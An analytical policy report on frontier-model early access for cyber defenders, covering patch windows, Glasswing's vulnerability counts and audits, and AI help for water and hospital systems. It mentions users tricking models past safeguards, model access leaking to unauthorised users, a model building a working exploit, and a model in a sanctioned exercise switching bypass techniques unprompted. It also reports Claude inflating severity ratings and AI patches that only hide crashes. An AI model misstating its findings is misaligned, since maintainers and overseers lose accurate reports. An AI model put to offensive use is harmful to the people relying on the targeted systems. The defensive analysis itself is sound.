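The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened in mid-July, about two weeks late. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that its value was still unclear. Experts doubted that a small, voluntary program could handle the large number of reports, and questioned its funding and the decision to have the Treasury oversee it. GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* adds that success depends on whether companies trust the program enough to share what they find. They have reason to be careful, since a central list of unpatched flaws would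 be valuable to an attacker.

Officials have also completed the voluntary framework for early access but haven't published it. Technology companies reviewed a draft at the White House on August 4, according to Forlini (2026), and Fortune (2026) reports that those present agreed to it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still secret in September, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found the same in mid-October. The public doesn't know which models count as covered or who the trusted partners are, so it can't tell whether the 30-day process is working.

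Some of the government's actions before the framework was ready are public. On June 12 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, including Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had just released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, and the controls forced Anthropic to withdraw it temporarily from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a general release twelve days later.

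For these reasons, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The head start can also be short when officials decide each case separately. For GPT-5.6 it was twelve days, which is enough time to test a model and warn some software makers, but few organisations could find and fix many flaws and install the fixes in that time.

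### Is thirty days enough?

A simple model shows why a short window achieves so little. Suppose defenders find flaws at a steady rate during a window of *W* days, and each flaw takes *d* days to go from discovery to an installed patch. By the time the window closes, they can have fixed only the flaws they found in its first *W* − *d* days. That is (*W* − *d*)/*W* of all the flaws they found, or none if *d* is longer than *W*.

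| Days from discovery to installed patch | 30-day window | 90-day window | 240-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 78% | 92% |
| 45 | 0% | 50% | 81% |
| 90 | 0% | 0% | 63% |

If a software maker needs 30 days to write and test a patch, and a hospital installs patches once a month, the hospital will fix a flaw about 45 days after it is found, on average. By the end of a 90-day head start, the hospital would have installed about half the patches for flaws found in that time, but after 30 days it would have installed none. Cutting the head start by two thirds can therefore remove all of its benefit.

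The model is too pessimistic in some ways. Attackers won't find every remaining flaw on the day they get the AI, and defenders can fix the most dangerous ones first. The 30 days also cover only the government's part of the head start. Glasswing's first partners had Mythos for six months before Anthropic opened that class of model to vetted applicants generally, and Anthropic still blocks most hacking work for everyone else.

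The Foundation for American Innovation proposes permanent access for vetted government teams, which would get each new model without a new approval process. This would help more than a slightly longer window because the teams could start work on the first day. Faster patching also helps, and it doesn't delay the model's release. In the table, cutting the patching delay from 45 days to 20 raises the share fixed within a 30-day window from zero to a third.

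### When access leaks

A head start helps defenders much less if attackers get the model too. The Foundation for American Innovation cites reports that unauthorised users have already accessed Mythos through an outside supplier's systems.

Every additional partner increases the risk of a leak. If each organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, and the chances are independent, a program with 50 members has a 39% chance of at least one leak in a year, and a program with 200 members has an 87% chance. Program designers should therefore expect leaks and plan to limit the damage.

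The harm from a leak depends on what gets out. If an intruder uses a partner's account, the developer can close it and check the records to see what the intruder did. If someone steals the model's parameters, they can run the model anywhere and nobody can switch it off. Defenders' findings can also leak, and a list of unpatched flaws in a power company's software would help even an attacker with no AI.

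Anthropic's rules mostly address stolen accounts. In the Cyber Verification Program, digital keys that give software access to the model must expire within seven days, and the two higher tiers don't allow such keys. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its user limit in one of those tiers, all its teams lose their special access until it complies. These measures limit how long an outsider can use a stolen login. They do less to stop an approved employee from misusing the model, so background checks and monitoring matter most for that risk.

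A program that gives defenders early access can still be useful even if access leaks. A few intruders with temporary access can do serious harm, but probably less than if every criminal could use the model freely from launch day. That advantage would shrink if the program grew so large that attackers could join easily.

### What waiting costs everyone else

Ee and Kraprayoon accept that restrictions delay a model's benefits, some of which could save lives. A medical researcher has no use for Mythos's hacking skills but might want its help with a new drug. If Anthropic withholds the whole model, the researcher has to wait too.

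One way to avoid most of this problem is to release a model with its dual-use hacking abilities blocked, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, so that ordinary customers can use its other abilities. This mainly hinders people who do security work without approval. A student learning to test websites may get refusals, and a small security company may wait more than two weeks for Red Team Access. Anthropic acknowledges that even approved users get some mistaken refusals.

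Early access for defenders is easiest to justify when the developer can restrict only the dangerous abilities. The GPT-5.6 delay was harder to justify because it kept the whole model from most users, including those with no interest in security. But restricting only some abilities requires effective safeguards. In June Anthropic said that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos's hacking abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did. If users can regularly trick a model into doing blocked work, releasing it with the dangerous abilities blocked still ends the defenders' head start.

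### Checking the developer's claims

When only a few organisations can use a model, few people can check what its developer says about it. The developer also has a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger, since a warning that a model is too dangerous to sell is good publicity. A government might delay a useful product unnecessarily if it believes an exaggerated warning, but defenders lose time to prepare if it dismisses a true one.

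Developers can safely publish some evidence before a flaw is patched. For many of the unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document describing the flaw. Once a patch is ready, the company can publish the document, and anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the text hasn't changed since April. This proves that Anthropic knew about the flaw by then, but it doesn't show how many of the model's other findings were wrong or how much the search cost.

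Outside tests would answer more of these questions, but the American process offers little independent checking. The NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that no outsider can catch the NSA's mistakes. It recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, carry out independent assessments, while government agencies still make the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and don't depend on AI companies for money.

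The Federation also wants the government to publish the qualifications for trusted partners. A water company could then see what it needed to change before applying. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple threshold, such as the amount of compute used in training, so that developers know when to expect a review. Compute is a crude measure of hacking ability, and developers could try to stay just below the threshold. Even so, a public threshold would let outsiders see whether officials treated similar models alike, without giving attackers the details of the tests.

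## What has early access achieved so far?

Defenders with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models have found flaws much faster than anyone can fix them, although a public competition in 2025 suggested that AI could do both quickly and cheaply.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge to test whether AI systems could find and patch software flaws without human help. The teams used commercial models that anyone could buy, so the contest didn't involve early access. But it tested repairing flaws as well as finding them, and the organisers knew how many flaws they had planted.

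Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe the August 2025 final. Seven of the original 42 teams reached it, and each received $85,000 in cloud computing and $50,000 in credits for AI models. For about 143 hours, their systems worked without human help on 53 tasks the organisers had made from real open-source programs, including some that hospitals rely on. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of which they modelled on old ones. A system earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a patch. It could also score by judging whether another tool's warning was correct and by matching related findings. Frequent mistakes lowered its total.

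Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%. DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws in the final and later corrected the number to 63, so older accounts have lower percentages.

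DARPA also reported an average cost of about $152 per task. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, contest manager Carney defines this as the cost of one success of any kind, which could be a patch or just a correct verdict on a warning, so it is not the price of fixing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. A single system would cost less, because the total includes up to seven teams doing the same work.

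The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18 such flaws and 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws in ten projects, 12 of which were patched.

Reliability decided much of the ranking. The network analyser Wireshark took up about a terabyte of disk space once the systems had prepared it for testing, which probably knocked out two of the leading teams. Zhang and colleagues also found that a standard technique, run alone in good conditions, could find about half of the planted flaws. The contest is therefore better evidence of whether AI systems can cope with messy real software than of whether they can find the most difficult flaws.

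All seven teams agreed to release their systems for free. The second-placed team made a version that runs on an ordinary laptop, described in Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025). Most of the others depended on the contest's cloud setup. *OSS-CRS* (2026) describes a common framework for running them elsewhere. Its developers used the framework to adapt the winning system and find 10 previously unknown bugs in eight projects. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, took over the framework in April 2026, according to Diecks's *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (2026). OpenSSF also hosts the fourth-placed team's system and has accepted a third tool. In February, OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) described contest teams finding bugs in the Linux kernel and in CUPS, a widely used printing system. It took eight months to find a permanent host for the framework,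 even though the tools were free and a public agency was promoting them.

### What Glasswing's partners found

Project Glasswing began the same month. Mozilla offers the best before-and-after comparison. Early in 2026, an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. Some of the difference may come from a longer or better-organised search, but a twelvefold increase is hard to explain without a much better model.

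Anthropic published other partners' results in May. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity, and considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. The security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many patches as usual in one release. After a month, the roughly 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws.

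The Hacker News reports that by October the total had grown to at least 129,000 verified flaws, which partners found between April and July. Anthropic's own scan of open-source software had added another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total have so far received a high or critical rating. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners supplied data for its survey. That estimate would be too high if the partners who found the most flaws were also the most likely to answer. The survey total also counts verified flaws whether or not partners fixed them, and outsiders can't check it.

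### The open-source scan, stage by stage

Anthropic's scan of open-source software is easier to follow because the company publishes counts for each stage. By May 22, Mythos Preview had searched more than 1,000 projects and reported 23,019 candidate flaws, of which it rated 6,202 as high or critical. People, mostly at outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 (91%) were real, though only 1,094 deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic had told the software's maintainers about 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75.

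Some of these flaws were dangerous. One was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an attack that would let a criminal set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to the user's device. The library's maintainers have since patched the flaw.

| Stage | High or critical, May 22 | All severities, May 22 | All severities, November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
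| Assessed by people | 1,752 | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 75 | 97 | 629 |

The last column comes from Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard, and the middle one from the May version of the same page. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer, independently recorded the May totals for reported and patched flaws at the time.

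The findings counted at one stage are not always a subset of those counted at the stage before, because some maintainers ask for unchecked findings, which Anthropic sends them directly. These made up 1,129 of the 1,596 reports in May and 3,225 of the 5,087 in November. Some are probably false alarms, so the number of reports overstates the number of real flaws that maintainers know about.

### VulnCheck's audit

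Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, draws a much harsher conclusion from Anthropic's records. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts just 217 of the 37,966 findings as fixed. Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings, while the number marked fixed had grown by 15. Garrity could attribute 442 CVE records (entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) to Anthropic. They made up about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers had exploited only two of them.

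The number of fixes is the weakest part of the audit. It comes from Anthropic's ledger, which lists individual findings, while the dashboard gives a total of 629 patches. The technology writer Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that using the smaller number makes the program look worse. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded a dashboard total of 421 in September. By November that total had grown by 208 patches, while the ledger had added 15. Still, Garrity is right to complain that the two records don't match, because outsiders can check a patch properly only if they know which flaw it fixed.

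The ledger also marks 1,654 of its 7,349 findings as duplicates, a term that Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses for repeats of its own findings. VulnCheck takes the duplicates as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic waited to report them, but repeats of Anthropic's own findings don't show that. They do weaken Anthropic's headline number, since they make up more than a fifth of the ledger, and there may be many more among the candidates that nobody has examined.

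Garrity has better grounds for doubting Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are true positives. The figure covers only the 6,376 findings that security firms reviewed, about 17% of the total. Its true positives include duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix. The firms also review the most serious candidates first, so the rate for the rest could be higher or lower.

Few of the flaws are known to have been exploited, perhaps because most are of little use to attackers, because maintainers fixed them in time, or because some attacks went unnoticed. The 442 records leave out flaws that Anthropic hasn't made public and those that partners fixed in their own products without crediting Anthropic.

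Neither side is neutral. VulnCheck sells competing intelligence about which flaws attackers use, and it advertises its products at the end of the audit. Anthropic is reporting on its own program and sells the models behind it. Cornelißen, who disputes parts of both accounts, also runs a small AI-based search for flaws.

### Three ways to calculate the fix rate

The share of flaws that maintainers have fixed depends heavily on what it is a share of.

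| Patched flaws as a share of | High or critical, May (75 patched) | All, May (97 patched) | All, November, dashboard (629 patched) | All, November, ledger (217 fixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1.2% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Flaws confirmed as real | 4.7% | 5.6% | 10.5% | 3.6% |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 14.2% | 6.1% | 12.4% | 4.3% |

The fix rate for November is 0.6% when measured against all candidate flaws and 12.4% when measured against reported ones, so critics and supporters can truthfully cite very different figures. Dividing by candidates is useful for judging the whole process, but it makes maintainers look slow to fix flaws that nobody has told them about. The share of reported flaws that have been fixed better shows how well maintainers are coping. According to the dashboard, that share doubled between May and November, partly because Anthropic removed duplicates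 from the count of reports.

Even that share is unfair to maintainers who received a report only the week before. Following one group of reports over time would be fairer. The published totals give a rough upper limit. If all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws they had heard about by May 22, maintainers would have fixed 39% of those flaws in more than five months. The software industry usually allows 90 days before making a flaw public. The true share is probably lower, because some of the patches must be for newer reports, though false alarms and duplicates among the 1,596 would push it up.

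Meanwhile, the number of reported but unpatched flaws has tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers have fixed about three a day since May. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the queue even if Anthropic stopped reporting new flaws.

### Why fixing takes longer

Before Anthropic reports a flaw through its normal process, someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, look for an existing fix and write to the maintainers. Between May and November, people reviewed about 27 findings a day, while the models added 91. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes one response, a free service that since October has sent the models' reports to projects that sign up as soon as the reports are ready, without human review. This shortens Anthropic's queue but leaves the checking to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS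 Scanner* (2026) says many projects already have more reports than they can handle, and recommends the service to those that are keeping up.

This checking has been time-consuming for the maintainers of curl, a program that a huge number of devices use to transfer data. In May they spent hours on five flaws that Mythos had supposedly confirmed, and found only one vulnerability, of low severity. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Anthropic later sent them another 45 reports. By early November, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had published the status of 34 of these. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine were still waiting for a decision. So curl had rejected about three quarters of the reports it had decided on.

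Other projects may reject fewer reports, because people have searched curl's code for years and the easy flaws are probably gone. But exaggerated severity ratings seem to be common. Among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If almost every report is rated high or critical, maintainers can't use the rating to decide what to fix first.

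Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public. This lets more people help check the reports and saves the maintainers from handling each one in secret, but attackers can read them too.

Much of the work also falls on people who aren't paid for it. The OpenJS Foundation supports widely used JavaScript projects, and volunteers do most of the security work in that field. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, explains that the foundation's team for publishing vulnerabilities stopped all security work except watching for emergencies from September 17 to October 6 so that its members could rest. No emergencies came. The curl project had taken a similar break in the summer. September was still the OpenJS team's busiest month so far, with 34 vulnerabilities published in just over two weeks. By late October, the team had published 146 in 2026, compared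 with three in all of 2025. Anthropic is only one source of this pressure, since the worldwide number of CVE records had more than doubled in a year.

Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. That would be about $7,900 for each of the 4,458 unpatched flaws, which should pay for a lot of repairs. It may be harder to find people who know the code well enough to change it safely.

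Companies that fix their own code move much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using a less capable model than Mythos. Anthropic says this is largely because they didn't have to go through volunteers and a formal disclosure process. This suggests that early access produces results fastest when the organisation that finds a flaw also controls the software.

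AI can also write patches, but someone has to check that they work. Zhang and colleagues gave the flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge to two simple AI agents. Among the patches that passed every automatic test, experts judged 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's to be wrong. Some hid the crash without removing its cause. One stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and another made a program waste memory. The two highest-scoring teams did better, but 16% and 21% of their patches were still wrong. These agents used models from early 2025, and today's models should make fewer mistakes. A maintainer still needs to read each patch, because a mistake in a popular library spreads to every program that uses it.

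Finally, users have to install the patch. Firefox updates itself on most computers, so Mozilla's fixes reach people quickly. Libraries like wolfSSL are built into other companies' products, so each manufacturer has to add the new version and send it to customers. Anthropic notes that its count of patches doesn't show how many people have installed them. In October, Poireault's magazine cited the credit rating company Moody's as saying that flaws attackers are exploiting typically take three months to patch. Industrial equipment can take longer, because operators may have to shut it down first.

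### How to tell whether risk has fallen

A count of fixed flaws can rise without making anyone much safer. A better measure would include how many machines each flaw affects and how long they stay exposed. If a flaw affects a million machines and their owners take 30 days to install the patch, it creates 30 million machine-days of exposure. A hundred flaws that each affect a thousand machines create 3 million in the same time. If all the flaws are equally dangerous, fixing the first one does ten times as much good as fixing the other hundred. Companies that send out automatic updates can often see which versions their customers run, but for libraries inside other products, someone would have to survey the devices to get this data.

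The number of flaws left also matters. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the ones they catch, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works for software. If one search finds *a* flaws, a separate search of the same code finds *b*, and *m* appear in both, the total is roughly *a* × *b* / *m*. If two searches each find 100 flaws, with 50 in common, the estimated total is 200, of which 50 are still hidden. With only 10 in common, the estimate rises to 1,000, with 810 still hidden. Similar AI models tend to find the same flaws, so this method will usually underestimate how many are left.

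The evidence from Firefox is discouraging in this respect. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious flaws in Firefox months after Mozilla had fixed the 271 that Mythos Preview found. Some of the 81 may be in newer code, but the first search clearly didn't find every flaw.

Different searches also sometimes find the same flaws. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In another case, according to VulnCheck, the security company AISLE found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. If several defenders find the same flaw, an attacker could probably find it too, so fixing it is more urgent than fixing a flaw that only one very expensive search can find.

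Attackers don't always need a software flaw. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes an attack in February in which someone with little skill used commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into devices. The devices had weak passwords and didn't require a second proof of identity. Patching every flaw in their software would not have stopped the attack.

The most direct test of early access is whether it makes organisations harder to break into. To measure this, Anthropic could admit some of the next qualified Glasswing applicants in random order and hire independent testers to attack both the early and the late group, with permission. Comparing current members with everyone else would be less reliable, because Anthropic picked organisations that already met its security requirements. The testers would record how often they got in and how long it took, including through stolen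 passwords and other routes that patches don't close. They should use the newest model available each time, since an organisation can become harder to break into with an old model but easier with a new one.

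## How can AI defences reach power grids, water systems and hospitals?

Patches are especially slow to reach power grids, water systems and hospitals. These services depend on operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and generators. Much of it is old and hard to switch off, and many of the organisations that run it have no security staff. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each started a large program to help, and some researchers want governments to do much more.

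### Why operational technology is hard to protect

In a water plant, small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers read sensors and start pumps, open valves or add disinfectant. Another system displays their readings on a screen for the operators. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America’s Sewer Systems Are Surprisingly Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks* (2026) explains that many utilities have connected this equipment to ordinary networks so staff can monitor distant pumping stations or suppliers can diagnose faults remotely, but attackers can use the same connections.

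The equipment often stays in service for decades and can be hard to fix. Mike Searight, a former chief information officer for the city of Waco, Texas, says in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) that the manufacturer has to certify a fix, the plant may have to shut down to install it, and sometimes no fix exists. The Government Accountability Office found that some water operators refuse even vital security updates because a failed update could interrupt service. That can be reasonable when an interruption is likely and an attack is only possible.

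The United States has about 170,000 drinking-water and wastewater systems, and the small and medium ones generally employ no security specialist. Cavendish, Vermont, has only two water operators. This fragmentation used to protect the sector because attackers had to break into utilities one at a time, and each break-in affected only a few thousand people. AI agents can do that repetitive work cheaply. The utilities also buy similar equipment. The Foundation for American Innovation found that more than half of the 713 official security notices affecting the water sector between 2010 and July 2026 concerned products from just four companies.

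In late July 2026, hackers attacked more than 30 water systems in Minnesota and others in at least six more states. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted over 100 targeted utilities that month, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. Most of the attackers tried to gain access but did not sabotage water treatment. In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, a pump stopped and workers took a couple of hours to restore the flow by hand. McLaughlin reports that the attackers appeared to choose easy targets, such as devices open to the internet that still had their factory passwords.

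Attacks this simple don't require AI, but AI lets less skilled people go further. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* describes an intruder who had shown no experience with industrial equipment but, within hours of entering a utility's office network, found a route to that equipment and pursued it. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, says such attacks are not yet autonomous. Other sectors are exposed too. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers broke into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days.

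### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose an AI model finds that a common pump controller obeys commands without checking who sent them. The manufacturer has to confirm the flaw, write a patch and test it on real controllers. AI helps most at this stage, since it can search the code, draft the patch and generate many of the tests.

The manufacturer then publishes a notice, and each utility has to work out whether it owns the controller. Many have no accurate list of their equipment. An AI model could build one from purchase records and network traffic, but someone may still have to drive to a pumping station and open a cabinet to check what is installed.

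Testing comes next, because each plant combines equipment differently and a patch that works in the manufacturer's laboratory might disrupt chemical dosing elsewhere. The US standards institute NIST recommends testing the patch offline or with the supplier, then installing it during a planned outage. If the plant has a digital twin, a software copy of its systems, AI could run many of the tests on it, but the operator still couldn't bring the outage forward while a town needs the water.

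The durations below are invented, but they show why faster discovery alone achieves little.

| Step | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 30 | 1 |
| Write and certify the patch | 90 | 45 |
| Identify the affected equipment | 30 | 5 |
| Test the patch for this plant | 30 | 20 |
| Wait for an outage and install it | 180 | 180 |
| Total | 360 | 251 |

In this example, AI shortens the whole process by about 30%, but finding the flaw thirty times faster accounts for only 8 percentage points of that. Reducing shutdown delays would help more. For instance, a plant with a spare pump could patch one pump's controller while the other pump kept the water flowing.

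The utility can also reduce the danger long before the patch is ready by taking the controller off the internet and blocking commands from the office network on the day it learns of the flaw. CISA already scans water utilities' internet-facing systems for free, so a small town can find an exposed device without a frontier model, but it still needs someone who can disconnect the device without losing control of the pump.

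### OpenAI's $1 billion for frontline defenders

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI announced a program to provide $1 billion in subsidised access to its Daybreak security models, training, technical support and partnerships (OpenAI, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). Operators of water systems and electricity grids get priority. State and local governments, smaller banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers can also apply, but applying guarantees neither funding nor access (OpenAI, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*).

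Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* reports that the $1 billion is credit toward OpenAI's own products. If it were divided equally among American water systems, each would get about $5,900 in credit. A utility could use that to check its software, but not to pay an electrician or buy a new controller. OpenAI separately offers verified government bodies half off the standard price of Daybreak Blue, its tier for common defensive work, but charges them full price for the more powerful Red tier.

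OpenAI is also running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of public bodies, including utilities, hospitals and schools. An initial group of defenders will get guided training and help checking findings and coordinating repairs. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids* that OpenAI extended Daybreak to Ukraine on September 23, and that the Ukrainian government plans to automate some of the security work in its critical infrastructure.

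The results OpenAI has described date from the launch, when 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, but these included security companies and police forces as well as infrastructure operators. After the July attacks, OpenAI had offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits and technical help. It says teams used this support to develop patches and confirm fixes while water service continued, but does not say how many utilities took part or how many flaws they fixed.

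OpenAI wants defenders to use up the $1 billion within six months, by early March 2027. That target could encourage fast uptake, but because it measures spending, a utility could help meet it by scanning the same software every night without becoming any safer.

### Anthropic's program for suppliers

Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, launched on October 8, works through companies that infrastructure operators already hire or buy from. *Anthropic's new plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) lists eleven founding partners, including the consultancies Accenture and Deloitte, the security companies CrowdStrike and Dragos, and the equipment makers Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. Anthropic gives them its frontier models, on-site engineers and threat research, which they use to find and fix flaws in their customers' systems.

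This suits operational technology because an equipment maker can fix its own product and a contractor may already know how a particular plant fits together. Rockwell is also one of the four companies whose products account for more than half of the water-sector notices. The other three, Siemens, Schneider Electric and ABB, are not founding partners.

It is less clear how the program will reach a town that can't afford a consultant. Sabin reports that Anthropic hasn't said whether partners get the models for free or who pays for computing. It is also unclear how partners will test fixes without disrupting service. If partners pass their costs on to customers, large power companies will probably benefit first.

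Anthropic has reported little from the program so far. It said at the launch that several partners were already using Claude to fix flaws. It had started a separate program for state and local governments in June. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) says that Anthropic has given models and technical support to more than half of US states through this program, while *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) says that it has offered them.

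| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives help | Operators, local governments, smaller banks, non-profits and maintainers | Security firms, consultancies and equipment makers, on behalf of operators |
| What they receive | Discounted models, training and technical support | Models, on-site engineers and threat research |
| Who pays | OpenAI covers the discount; operators cover any remaining price and the repairs | Not stated for models and computing |
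| Reported at launch | 2,000 organisations and workspaces using Daybreak as a whole | Several partners already using Claude to fix flaws |

The companies have been fairly open about the limits. Anthropic (2026) says Project Glasswing has not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It also calls critical infrastructure "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix", and plans to start with a small group of providers to learn what works. To compare the programs fairly, outsiders would need to know how many plants each one reached, how many fixes those plants installed and how often a fix interrupted service.

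### Practising on copies of real systems

In summer 2025, Anthropic and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, studied how AI could help protect a water plant through adversary emulation. In this practice, defenders re-create an attacker's methods to see which attacks get through and which alarms fail. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how PNNL researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 tools for operating on computer networks and told it in ordinary language to attack a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant.

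PNNL estimated that the model cut the time its researchers needed to reconstruct an attack from several weeks to three hours. In one run, a tool for bypassing a Windows security feature failed, and the model switched to another known technique without being told to.

The speed matters because defenders should repeat an attack after every change they make. A team could test about 17 changes a year if each reconstruction took three weeks, or two in a working day if each took three hours. But the comparison relies on the laboratory's estimate, and the researchers had built some of the attack tools beforehand. The experiment also covered only testing. The researchers didn't install a fix on a working pump or measure whether a plant became harder to break into.

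Hospitals have a similar testing problem, with more varied equipment. One ward may contain drug pumps, heart monitors and scanners from a dozen manufacturers, and staff can't restart a pump while a patient depends on it. UPGRADE, a program of the US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), aims to automate finding and patching flaws. Ee and Kraprayoon put its funding at more than $40 million. Equipment makers, security experts and hospital IT staff are working on it together, and one team is building digital twins of entire hospitals.

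A tool could use such a copy to install a patch on the simulated pump and check that its alarm still reached the nurses before anyone changed the real one. But the copy would have to be updated whenever the hospital bought new monitors or rearranged its network. Ee and Kraprayoon recommend UPGRADE as a model for ports, water utilities and power grids, but they report no results from it. UPGRADE's budget is less than $7,000 for each of the roughly 6,000 hospitals in the United States, which is enough to develop the tools but not to install them everywhere.

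McLaughlin reports that DARPA is funding a more ambitious project at Vanderbilt University to train AI agents that defend water systems against attackers in real time. Such an agent could respond faster than a town's only operator. But it would need strict limits, because blocking a legitimate command could stop a pump just as an attack would.

### A government-led push

Ee and Kraprayoon doubt that the market will deliver AI defences fast enough. Small utilities and hospitals are a fragmented group of customers with little money, so security companies have little reason to build products for them. The two researchers want a program like Operation Warp Speed, the US government effort that sped up the development and distribution of Covid vaccines.

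The government would begin by choosing whom to help. It could try to reach as many organisations as possible, for example by improving the tools of a security provider with thousands of customers, or it could focus on the places where a failure would do the most harm. For civilian systems, Ee and Kraprayoon put energy, water, transport and communications first. They would also consider recovery time, since a well-protected grid might recover in hours but a damaged water plant could take days. CISA is similarly concentrating on "crown jewels", the systems whose disruption would have the greatest impact, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*.

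Ranking plants one at a time could leave towns like Braham at the bottom of the list. But 500 towns of that size have 850,000 residents in total, and an AI agent might attack them all through the same controller. Ee and Kraprayoon partly address this by also prioritising software and hardware that many sectors share.

Engineers would next turn general AI models into tools for specific jobs, such as listing a utility's equipment or testing a patch. National laboratories would provide digital twins, AI companies would supply models and compute, and operators would explain what their plants need. People would keep control of critical decisions until the tools had proved reliable in real conditions. Besides funding this work directly, the government could promise to buy any tool that met a set standard, which would give companies a reason to build such tools before they had other customers.

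Finally, engineers would work with the operators to install the tools. Ee and Kraprayoon cite Palantir, which places engineers with its military and intelligence customers, and suggest a national program to train people for this work and send them where they are most needed. The Foundation for American Innovation wants something similar for water systems, based on the "circuit riders" the Department of Agriculture funds to travel between rural utilities and fix technical problems.

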